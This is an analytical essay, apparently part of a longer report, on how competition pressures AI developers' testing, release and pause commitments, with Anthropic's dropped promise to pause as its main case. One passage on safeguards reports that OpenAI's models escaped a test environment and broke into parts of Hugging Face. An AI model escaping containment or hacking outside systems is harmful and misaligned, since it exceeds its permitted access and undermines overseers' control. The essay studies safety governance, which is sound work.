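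The members were dirtier to begin with, so some of the difference may reflect which companies joined, not the programme itself. The whole industry was also getting cleaner. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed this mainly to public pressure and more efficient production. An industry representative replied that the industry had since replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme that outside organisations would verify. Outside verification answered one of the main criticisms, but only for security.

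AI developers' safety frameworks resemble early Responsible Care in that the companies wrote the standards themselves and began without penalties. However, there are far fewer frontier developers than chemical companies, and journalists and researchers watch each one closely, so it is harder for a developer with poor practices to benefit from the others' reputation. But King and Lenox could check the chemical companies' record only because a federal law required plants to report their toxic releases every year. AI has no comparable public measure of how much risk each developer creates, so the same kind of failure could go unnoticed for longer.

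## How commercial pressure enters a decision to train or release a model

Competition affected safety at Boeing through a series of modest choices about sensors, manuals and training, and nobody had to decide to build a dangerous plane. Releasing an AI model also takes several decisions. A developer tests what the model can do, assesses the risk, adds safeguards and hears advice from its safety staff. Executives then decide whether to release the model, and a release often starts with a small group. Delay has a downside at every step, and the company can save time at each one in a different way.

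### Testing the model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 2025, sets most of the company's rules for releasing a model. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. A new model first goes through automated tests. If it scores below a preset level, the company's Safety Advisory Group can conclude that it lacks the dangerous ability being tested and ask for no further evidence. The group can instead request a "deep dive", which may involve outside experts or a laboratory study. This takes much longer: the virology trial with novices took eight weeks. A developer that releases a new model every two months would have to hold one back for a whole cycle to get such evidence.

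When a company is under pressure to release a model, testing time is the easiest thing to cut. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to examine its newest models. GPT-4 had been tested for six months, and one person who took part said some dangerous abilities were found only after two months. The newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure. Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI said automation had made its tests more efficient. Both accounts could be true, because automated tests save time when checking for dangers people have already thought of but are less likely to find new ones.

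OpenAI has since changed its practice. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. The company acknowledges that the new requirements slow its releases, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time. But its framework sets no minimum number of days for testing, so managers could shorten testing again without breaking a published rule.

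A developer can also test one version of a model and release another. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) generally requires a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. Later versions need a full assessment only if they are markedly more capable and the company believes the difference could undermine its case that the risk is acceptable. This is sensible for small updates, since repeating every test would take time and find little, but the company that judges whether an update is small is also the one that wants to release it.

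### Assessing the risk

Test results rarely settle whether a model is dangerous, so someone has to interpret them. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does this, while Anthropic's own specialists draft a risk report for executives to approve. Interpretation takes little time, but a finding of danger can cause months of delay because it triggers expensive safeguards. Outsiders would struggle to detect commercial pressure at this step, because a specialist can give in to it by reading an ambiguous result a little more favourably, without anyone breaking a rule or being overruled.

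Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the 2026 version of Anthropic's safety framework, has described this pressure. The earlier version would have required Anthropic to slow down or pause alone if it found that a model had crossed certain higher thresholds. Karnofsky felt heavy pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards would be strong enough in time. He does not think the company made any unreasonable decisions. Senior employees rarely admit such pressure at their own company, but Karnofsky was also defending the decision to drop the promise to pause, and he cited the pressure as one reason for dropping it.

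Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attaches lighter consequences to such findings, but the findings still depend on judgement. Models cross one threshold if AI progress doubles and the automation of research plausibly explains much of the increase. METR found roughly such a doubling at Anthropic on well-defined tasks and attributed most of it to AI. Whether that meets the threshold depends on how well those tasks represent overall progress and which earlier period is used as the baseline. If Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the threshold and removes important information from a risk report on that model, it must get an outside review of the report.

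A company can leave less room for wishful thinking by deciding in advance where the burden of proof lies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, describes treating some models as having crossed a threshold because OpenAI could not rule out that they had. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that OpenAI slowed the release of Astra in August for this reason.

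### Adding safeguards

A model that reaches OpenAI's High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. The Safety Advisory Group judges whether they are adequate. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the stricter rules that followed caused significant costs and delays to research. Monitoring alone adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. In Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, OpenAI vice president Amelia Glaese said staff could not proceed until their training runs met the new requirements, however long that took.

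OpenAI also changed how it handles uncertain security alerts. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm; otherwise, the company expects them to pause the activity. Without such a rule, the work could continue while people argued about the alert.

Weaker safeguards can save a developer money and time, and developers' published safety frameworks sometimes openly allow for them. Google DeepMind recommends only moderate protection against theft for models that could greatly help with cyberattacks, partly because stricter security would slow innovation. When assessing a model, it may also consider whether a rival has already released an equally capable one with weaker safeguards, since another such model would add less risk. OpenAI may also adjust its safeguards in response to a rival's release, but only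 if it announces the change, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and remains more protective than the rival.

### Who can stop a release

The three companies differ in who makes the final decision and who can overturn it:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | In-house specialists, usually with some outside feedback | Internal safety councils |
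| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Launch Review forum |
| Can they reject the advice? | Yes | Yes | The framework does not specify |
| Role of the board | Can reverse the decision | Must approve in one special case | The framework does not specify |

At OpenAI, executives appoint the members of the advisory group for one-year terms and can make a decision without consulting it. Under the framework, the group cannot "filibuster". A safety committee of the board can demand information, and the board can reverse a decision. But directors get much of their information from executives, and reversing a release cannot undo harm that has already happened.

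Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer carries out the company's safety policy and, along with the chief executive, must approve important decisions. They normally inform the board afterwards, as well as the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors. But if they justify going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models already pose similar dangers, the board and the trust must also approve the risk report. This is a useful check on reasoning that a race encourages, but it also gives executives a reason to argue instead that the model's own risk is low, since they can then go ahead without that approval.

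Before a release, Google DeepMind requires "the appropriate governance function" to accept the remaining risk, but it does not name that function. Google (2026) identifies the company's Launch Review forum as the body that approves model releases. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describes two councils that also review its work, one led by co-founder Shane Legg. A critical review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the framework's governance section thin and its outside accountability limited. Because the requirement is vague, outsiders cannot tell who is responsible for accepting a risk.

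Advisers may also find it harder to object if none of them sees all of a model's risks. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that in July 2026 the company gave the team's work to senior staff in other teams, with separate owners for biology and cybersecurity. Apparently nobody lost a job, and specialists inside those teams may spot some problems sooner. But if a model falls just short of several thresholds, someone may need to consider the dangers together. OpenAI still slowed Astra the following month, so the change did not prevent caution in that case, although the company has not disclosed who made the decision.

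### When a company gains from waiting

Suppose an executive is deciding whether to spend another month on tests and safeguards. The figures here are invented. Waiting would cost the company $100 million in lost sales. Releasing the model now would carry a 2% chance of an accident that does $100 billion of damage. The extra month would cut that chance to 1%, so the expected harm would fall from $2 billion to $1 billion.

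A company that cares only about money waits if

share of the harm it bears × fall in expected harm > cost of delay.

Delaying a model's release might cost a company $100 million and prevent $1 billion in harm. If the company bears all of that harm, it waits. If it bears only 5%, waiting saves it $50 million, so it releases the model now. That leaves the company $50 million better off and everyone else $950 million worse off, not counting what customers gain from getting the model earlier. The company would wait only if it bore more than 10% of the harm.

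Competition changes the result by raising the cost of delay:

| Situation | Cost of a month's delay | Share of harm at which the decision flips | Decision at a 5% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No close rival | $40 million | 4% | Wait |
| Some competition | $100 million | 10% | Release |
| Rival about to release | $300 million | 30% | Release |

If the company bore 5% of the harm, it would wait as long as it had no close rival. If it bore only 1%, it would release the model immediately even as a monopolist, because waiting would save it only $10 million. Reducing competition would not solve the problem in that case, because the problem is that other people bear the harm.

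An optimistic risk assessment can also change the decision. A company that bears 15% of the harm saves $150 million by waiting, more than the $100 million that waiting costs. If its specialists underestimate the benefit of waiting by half, the company will put the saving at $75 million and go ahead, even if nobody there intends any harm.

The share of the harm that a company bears also tends to shrink as the harm grows, since shareholders cannot lose more than the company is worth. The Associated Press, in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), put Anthropic's value at roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November. Even a company that large could pay for at most 17.5% of a catastrophe that did $10 trillion of damage. Executives may care about strangers as well as profits, and both OpenAI and Anthropic say they do, but the gap between the company's losses and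 the total damage shows how much they would sometimes have to sacrifice to act on that concern.

### Release, and decisions before it

Companies can be cautious and lose less business by releasing a model in stages. Axios reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both give some models to selected partners first. This approach gives a company some early customers and lets it learn how people use the model while fewer of them can misuse it.

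A model can do damage before any customer has it, as the Hugging Face incident showed. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally the document would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI treats that standard as an aspiration. OpenAI has also built a control room that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. This helps only if someone is willing to give the order, and the cost of interrupting a training run gives people a reason to hesitate.

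Companies can also save time on paperwork. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months instead of one for each model, though it must analyse a significantly more capable model separately. OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models, and may skip the update if it plans to release a stronger model in less than a month. This avoids work on a model that the company is about to replace. However, customers may keep using the older model, and a company that is always about to release another could skip updates repeatedly.

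### Investors

A delay can cost a company more once its shares are publicly traded, because investors react immediately. At Anthropic's market value after its first day of trading, a 1% fall in the share price would erase about $17.5 billion. Employees who hold shares, including those who assess risks, would lose money too.

The evidence that listings have changed particular decisions is weaker. In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing for expected stock market listings, but Axios reports that they responded differently to safety concerns. Anthropic argued in a 186-page report that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, and days later OpenAI paused some of its work. Preparing for a listing cannot by itself explain both choices. Listed companies also risk lawsuits if they mislead shareholders about a serious danger, which gives executives a reason to look for problems and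 disclose them.

### Staff who object

Safety staff have complained about commercial pressure for years. Around half of OpenAI's safety-focused employees left in the few months up to August 2024, according to Fortune (2024). Mira Murati, the company's chief technology officer until that autumn, often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and the commercial team. Jan Leike, who left for Anthropic, complained that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products".

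In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He thought that many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, and that Anthropic understood the danger but had persuaded itself that it had to stay in the race because a less careful rival would go ahead anyway. NDTV Profit's *'Gambling With Our Lives'* (2026) reports that he called this a "hubristic gamble".

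Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, before he owned any of its shares, so he had no stake in its valuation. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*. He feared that people would skip steps in oversight as the pressure grew. His resignation is therefore evidence only that an insider expected people to cut corners. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

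Dismissals are harder to interpret. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* summarizes a February 2026 Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had fired a safety executive who opposed its plan to allow erotica in ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false".

In October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak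 said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing the messages and the company's rules. A company has to protect some secrets, even from evaluators. But the three researchers also feared that OpenAI's communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement, which could happen even if the company was right about its rules. If colleagues become unsure what they may tell an evaluator, some will probably say less.

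Anthropic's policy includes protections against this problem. Staff can report violations anonymously, the company promises not to retaliate, and it does not use contracts to stop former employees from raising safety concerns. These protections cover internal reports and public criticism, but do not specify how much confidential information an employee may share with an evaluator.

Employees can also discourage a company from hurrying, because skilled researchers are scarce and may resign. Andrew Freedman, who co-founded the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the August pause. Several safety leaders, including Heidecke, had already left. When researchers resign, though, fewer people remain inside the company to argue for caution over the next model.

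### Reputation, customers and the law

Public promises can push a company towards caution even when no law enforces them. Karnofsky credits Anthropic's old framework with making its models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. The work required many teams to cooperate, and a published goal backed by leadership made it harder for any of them to put it off. When someone proposed weakening a safeguard, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next report.

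Large customers give AI companies reasons both to strengthen safeguards and to loosen them. They may avoid a supplier after a serious breach, but Karnofsky describes customers who complained when safeguards blocked legitimate work, and others who asked for exemptions.

Large enough legal penalties can change the calculation. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its frontier AI law, far less than the $100 million cost of delay in the invented example. The EU can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or $1.5 billion for a company with sales of $50 billion. If releasing a model a month early broke EU rules and the company expected a 10% chance of the full fine, the expected penalty would be $150 million, and waiting would be cheaper. At a 5% chance, the expected penalty would fall to $75 million. The company would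 still wait if it also bore 5% of the harm, because waiting would save it another $50 million, for a total of $125 million.

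## Why promises to pause are hard to keep

Executives can rewrite or cancel a voluntary promise to pause when it becomes inconvenient, which they cannot do with a fine. A company usually makes such a promise while its models are weak and a pause seems remote. By the time the promise applies, the models are powerful, customers depend on them and rivals are close behind, so the company has much to lose by pausing.

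Economists call this problem time inconsistency, which means that a plan that looked best in advance no longer looks best when the time comes to carry it out. As an invented example, suppose a three-month pause costs a company a fifth of its sales for that quarter, and breaking its promise to pause would cost it $500 million in lost trust. If the company has annual sales of $100 million, the pause costs $5 million, so it keeps its word. If it has annual sales of $50 billion, the pause costs $2.5 billion, and a company that cares only about money breaks its word, even if it made the promise sincerely. The damage from a broken promise may grow with the company, but not necessarily as fast.

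### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework, is the best-documented case. The first version, from September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 covered models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever it could build stronger models but could not yet meet the safety level they required.

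The company planned to test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods). It designed the tests to give a warning slightly below the level of ability it considered dangerous. If a model triggered a warning and the safeguards were not ready, staff would pause training and study the risk. If the model had already passed the dangerous level, they would lock down its weights and consider deleting them.

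Anthropic also tried to make the promise easier to keep. It committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause. In a footnote, it said that another company's dangerous model would not justify Anthropic having one. It made an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic might then loosen its restrictions, but only after consulting governments.

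In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called its promise to pause perhaps the most notable part of its framework and said it was adopting the framework unilaterally. But the company could always amend the policy, provided its board approved the change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the company published the change before it took effect.

### Earlier revisions

Anthropic revised the policy three times before it dropped the pause. In October 2024 it extended the maximum interval between full tests from three months to six, because the shorter limit had led to rushed work. It also decided that early signs of self-copying would prompt more tests instead of automatically requiring stricter safeguards. GovAI points out that the same revision widened the emergency exception, a change that drew less notice. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if any other developer passed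 one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. If Anthropic did so, it would have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before it trained models at the level below. It said that dangerous abilities do not emerge in neat groups. In May, the same month it first activated its ASL-3 safeguards, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that criminals were more likely to get help with weapons by tricking a model than by stealing one. This may be right, but the timing gives outsiders reason to wonder about the motive.

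By then, a pause had become one of Anthropic's last options. If the ASL-3 safeguards were not ready, the company could use quicker interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. If it could not do that, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights. It would also pause the training of any equally capable model until the company met the security standard. It expected to need these stronger steps only rarely.

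Some revisions strengthened the policy by giving Anthropic new reasons to pause. They added thresholds for AI that could speed up AI research and for AI that could help state weapons programmes. Anthropic also managed to put the ASL-3 safeguards in place without an excessive burden, so up to that point the promise to pause had never required a large sacrifice.

### What replaced the pause

The next level would have been much harder to meet, because Anthropic expected that the most capable models would need protection against theft by governments. It cited a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that the strictest level of such security is not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. In February 2026 Anthropic gave three reasons for rewriting the policy: its tests could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political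 climate had turned against regulation, and no company could meet the highest requirements alone.

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own plans include keeping the ASL-3 protections already in place. Its recommendations for the industry include security strong enough to resist most state attackers, and a strong argument that a model will not make catastrophe significantly more likely. Under the old policy, as GovAI puts it, Anthropic started with strict safeguards and could weaken them if competitors did not match them. Under the new one, it starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

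Anthropic now relies mainly on public disclosure instead of the threat of a pause. Besides its regular risk reports, it publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding safety goals on which it grades itself. By April 2026 it had met two of them by launching research projects on unconventional forms of security and finishing an internal report on data retention. Launching research projects is much easier than making them succeed, but Anthropic then replaced that goal with more detailed ones.

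Four smaller revisions followed between April and July. Anthropic added that it remained free to pause whenever it chose, and would "strongly consider" doing so in cases the policy does not cover. It gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In July it committed to disclosing every redaction in a public report, but it now requires only that at least 200 employees see the unredacted version, where it had previously promised to show it to all regular staff.

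### When Anthropic would still have to delay

An appendix to the policy describes three situations in which Anthropic's duties depend on its competitors. The first two concern only "highly capable" models, which are those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost or that have helped to double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | Evidence that triggers the duty | What Anthropic must do |
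|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Delay until it matches or exceeds their overall protection |
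| General upleveling | Strong evidence that one competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

To show that it leads, Anthropic would need to know about its rivals' unreleased models, which public benchmarks do not cover. The information rivals publish may be evidence against a lead, as OpenAI's figures on its accelerating pretraining are. Executives who want to avoid a delay only have to conclude that the evidence of a lead is unclear.

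The second situation is also hard to reach, because one careless or secretive competitor is enough to remove the duty. If there were four relevant competitors, and each had an independent 70% chance of providing convincing evidence, the chance that all four would do so would be 24%. If every developer adopted the same clause, each might wait for the others to be the first to prove they were safe.

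General upleveling is the easiest duty to trigger, because developers like to publicise their safeguards and the duty is not limited to highly capable models. But it is also the weakest. When OpenAI paused part of its training in August, that did not by itself oblige Anthropic to delay anything.

The appendix therefore requires no delay when the race is close and at least one rival is careless, which is when the formal models predict the fewest precautions. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, describes the appendix as a signal of Anthropic's intentions and says that solving the coordination problem would need a different mechanism.

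### Competitor clauses at other companies

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made an unusual promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AI able to outperform people at most economically valuable work. At the time, OpenAI was a nonprofit with no product to lose. In its first safety framework, from December 2023, it promised not to develop a model further if the risk remained critical after safeguards. That framework had no clause about competitors. OpenAI added one in April 2025 but still required itself to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

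Under its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind would pause development or deployment, or take other steps, if a model reached a threshold before its safeguards were ready. In February 2025 the company added that its adoption of the framework's protections might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

Meta promised in February 2025 to stop developing a model that reached its critical threshold if safeguards could not reduce the risk. But a model reached that threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. Read literally, this means Meta's model could fall below the threshold if a rival had an equally dangerous one.

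| Framework | Conduct of rivals that matters | Effect on the company's own duties |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | One passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | It may lower its safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Others do not adopt similar protections | It may not adopt some protections |
| Meta, February 2025 | One already has a model that makes the same attack possible | Its own model may not count as critical |
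| OpenAI, April 2025 | One releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | It may lower its safeguards but must stay more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | None will soon match its highly capable model, or all relevant competitors are demonstrably careful | Anthropic must delay if its own protection falls short |

OpenAI's clause is the easiest for outsiders to check, because it applies only after a rival has released a model, and OpenAI must announce any change. Anthropic's 2024 clause could apply when a rival was merely about to pass a threshold, and Anthropic would largely have judged that for itself. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival requires little if the rival has almost no safeguards. OpenAI may also change the clause in the rewrite it announced in August.

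### Karnofsky's case for dropping the promise

Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, before he joined Anthropic. He says the policies were meant to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks, and that getting one company to pause alone was never a main goal. In its original proposal, METR suggested that a cautious developer might keep going if others were rushing ahead, provided it said openly that this was no longer safe.

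He first argues that rigid commitments often set the wrong goals. The 2023 policy specified safeguards that would make the risk low, with no assessment of whether anyone could build them in time. The goal of making models hard to trick was ambitious but achievable, and he thinks it worked. The security goals worked less well. Staff concentrated on stopping thieves from copying model weights, and may have neglected many duller improvements that would have protected the company against a wider range of attacks.

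Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the capabilities relevant to the next level within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to protect the models against states by then without something like a pause, potentially for years. He thought the company could only try long shots or make small improvements and hope that the deadline would not come soon. He compares the problem to a 5-kilometre race, in which a runner trying to beat a personal record will probably finish faster than one trying to beat the world record. He also fears that employees who find a rule unreasonable will satisfy its wording and neglect its purpose.

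His second argument concerns what he calls a grey zone, where a company can show neither that a model is safe nor that it is dangerous. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk of its model helping novices build weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a large laboratory trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that promised to pause as soon as it could not rule out danger might have to stop years before it could persuade a government to stop anyone else.

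Finally, he doubts that stopping alone would help. Some companies close behind Anthropic would treat its pause as an opportunity, and might find it easier to raise money and recruit staff. Anthropic would lose influence and look alarmist. He thinks the leader of a race is in the best position to propose a draw, because nobody can dismiss the proposal as an excuse for losing.

Karnofsky also explains why Anthropic dropped its promise before it would have had to pause. He had seen in his own work that the old policy was already putting pressure on the company's risk assessments. Dropping the promise at the last moment would also have taught other companies that such commitments are abandoned as soon as they become inconvenient. He accepts that pausing alone could be right in some future situations, and has a private document describing them, but he is not confident enough in any description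 to turn it into a commitment.

The argument about targets is persuasive because Anthropic can point to work that the old policy distorted. The grey zone is real too, but it is at least as good a reason to choose a different trigger for a pause as to have almost no trigger. Anthropic could, for example, have promised to pause if an independent panel judged a catastrophe more likely than some stated level. If Anthropic published the private document, even without promising to follow it, outsiders could compare the company's later decisions with what it had once thought reasonable.

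In February Karnofsky did not believe that any frontier developer would slow down significantly by itself because of such a policy, but that view depends on circumstances that may be changing. OpenAI's short, partial pause in August is only weak evidence against his view. However, the heads of Anthropic and several rivals have now backed an industry-wide slowdown, so a company that pauses is less likely to look deluded than one that paused in February.

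### What the critics say

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promise to stop developing AI if its safeguards fell behind. He still counts the promise as broken, because people relied on it. Some took jobs at Anthropic partly because of it, and others accepted the company's continued development of AI as a compromise on that condition.

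Anthropic correctly replies that it could always revise the policy. But Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. When a critic complained that the conditions for a pause were unclear, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic quoted the promise to pause and called such complaints lazy. Hubinger now says he was describing the conditions as they stood and did not mean that they could never change. Drake Thomas, another employee, supports the new policy but concedes that he and his colleagues showed poor judgement in making the old commitments sound much firmer than they were.

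The quality of the new policy is a separate question from the breaking of the old promise. Habryka, for example, thinks the original policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should hold the company responsible for having made the promise. Karnofsky, by contrast, wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without assuming that loosening a commitment is bad in itself.

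Mowshowitz reasonably replies that no law enforced the promise, so the main penalty for breaking it was public anger. If critics excused a company whenever it had good reasons, the next voluntary commitment would have even less force, because a company under competitive pressure can nearly always find reasons. Karnofsky is right that fear of embarrassment can keep a bad policy in place. But the same fear is supposed to make Anthropic meet its Roadmap goals, so the company needs the public to take broken promises seriously.

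Mowshowitz also objects to treating the new policy as a small extension of the 2024 competitor clause. That clause let Anthropic relax its safeguards only if a rival had already passed a threshold or was about to, whereas the new policy lets Anthropic cross the threshold first. Chris Painter of METR welcomed the new risk reports but worried that, without a fixed line, danger could increase gradually without setting off an alarm. NASA's managers had the same problem with the shuttle's damaged seals before the Challenger accident.

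Max Tegmark leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit whose expert reviewers grade AI companies on safety. He responded to the change with a joke about Anthropic forgetting its promises. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, could not recall an AI company keeping a promise to do something safe and expensive when the time came to pay for it. His one exception was Demis Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for DeepMind in order to sell it to Google under a deal that included an ethics board. Yudkowsky said Google then broke its promises about the board.

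GovAI's reviewers, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, were fairly negative about the change at first but became more positive. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and fallen behind if it ever had to pause. It could have kept the promise and used the competitor clause to escape it, which would have tempted it to understate the danger of its own models. Or it could drop the promise openly and add other measures, which is the option they prefer. They credit the company for keeping its existing safeguards and for assessing models it uses only internally.

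Williams and Freund also see drawbacks in Anthropic's decision. Releasing a model without adequate safeguards would once have been an obvious breach, and a pause would have been a credible warning to governments. A report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies going ahead will not have the same effect. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by then, and some may use the decision as an excuse to weaken theirs without copying Anthropic's new reports. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic could have made more promises that do not depend on rivals, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for every model above a certain level of ability. These would be a small burden, so competition can hardly explain their absence.

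### Correction or concession

The change looks partly like a correction of problems that a company without competitors would also have had to fix. Anthropic found that the old thresholds were ambiguous when it tried to apply them. Two weeks before the rewrite, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached one of its thresholds for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming more subjective than it would like. Karnofsky had begun to push for the change in February 2025, a year before it took effect, so it was not a hurried response to one rival's release.

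Without competitors, Anthropic would not have had the same reason to give up the pause. Karnofsky writes that slowing down to meet the highest security requirements might be a good idea if the rest of the industry could be relied on to do the same. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change by saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". By their own account, dropping the pause was a concession to competition, although they believe it was the right one. The new policy also keeps the safeguards that Anthropic had already paid for and makes the most expensive future ones depend on other companies. If the only problem had been that the promise was badly aimed, one would expect Anthropic to replace it with a better-aimed promise that was equally demanding.

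Timing is harder to interpret, because a company would announce the change before the promise came due whether it wanted to be honest or to avoid a scandal. Internal documents would help, as they did at Boeing. If early drafts contained a narrower promise to pause and executives removed it because of a rival's progress, that would suggest that competition caused the change. If the drafts showed safety staff asking for more flexibility because the rules were wasting their time, that would support Karnofsky's explanation.

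Outsiders can also watch what Anthropic does next. If it lowers its Roadmap goals shortly before it releases important models, it is probably using the flexibility to protect its release schedule. If it supports a law that would require every developer to pause under the conditions it once set for itself, that would fit its claim that the problem was acting alone. The clearest test would be a long delay that hurt the company, especially if a rival was catching up. Mowshowitz has promised to publicly admit he was wrong if that happens.

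## How well AI companies have kept their safety commitments

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause before the conditions for a pause were met. Other safety commitments have come due, and researchers have scored how well companies kept them. These scores cover many promises but are weak evidence of how a company behaves when caution would put it at a disadvantage. Better evidence comes from cases where models reached a dangerous level, and from accidents.

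### Scoring the promises

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting unreleased model weights from theft and reporting publicly on what the companies' models could do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what each had published by the end of December 2024.

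The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI did best with 83%, and Apple did worst with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cutoff for evidence. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where companies averaged 17% across three indicators and 11 of them scored zero.

Wang and colleagues gave a point only when a company's own publications showed that it had acted, so a company that complied without disclosing it got the same zero as one that did nothing. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and companies have good reason to keep some security details private. Several of the 16 companies develop few models of their own, so they had few weights to protect. The 17% is therefore better evidence of poor disclosure than of poor security. Wang and colleagues think companies could reveal more without harming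 their security, and they suggest that signatories report on their progress six months after making a commitment.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more signed later, and by the end of 2025, 12 of the 20 had published one. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released a draft on the day the Paris summit opened and promised a final version within three months, but took six. The signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set themselves.

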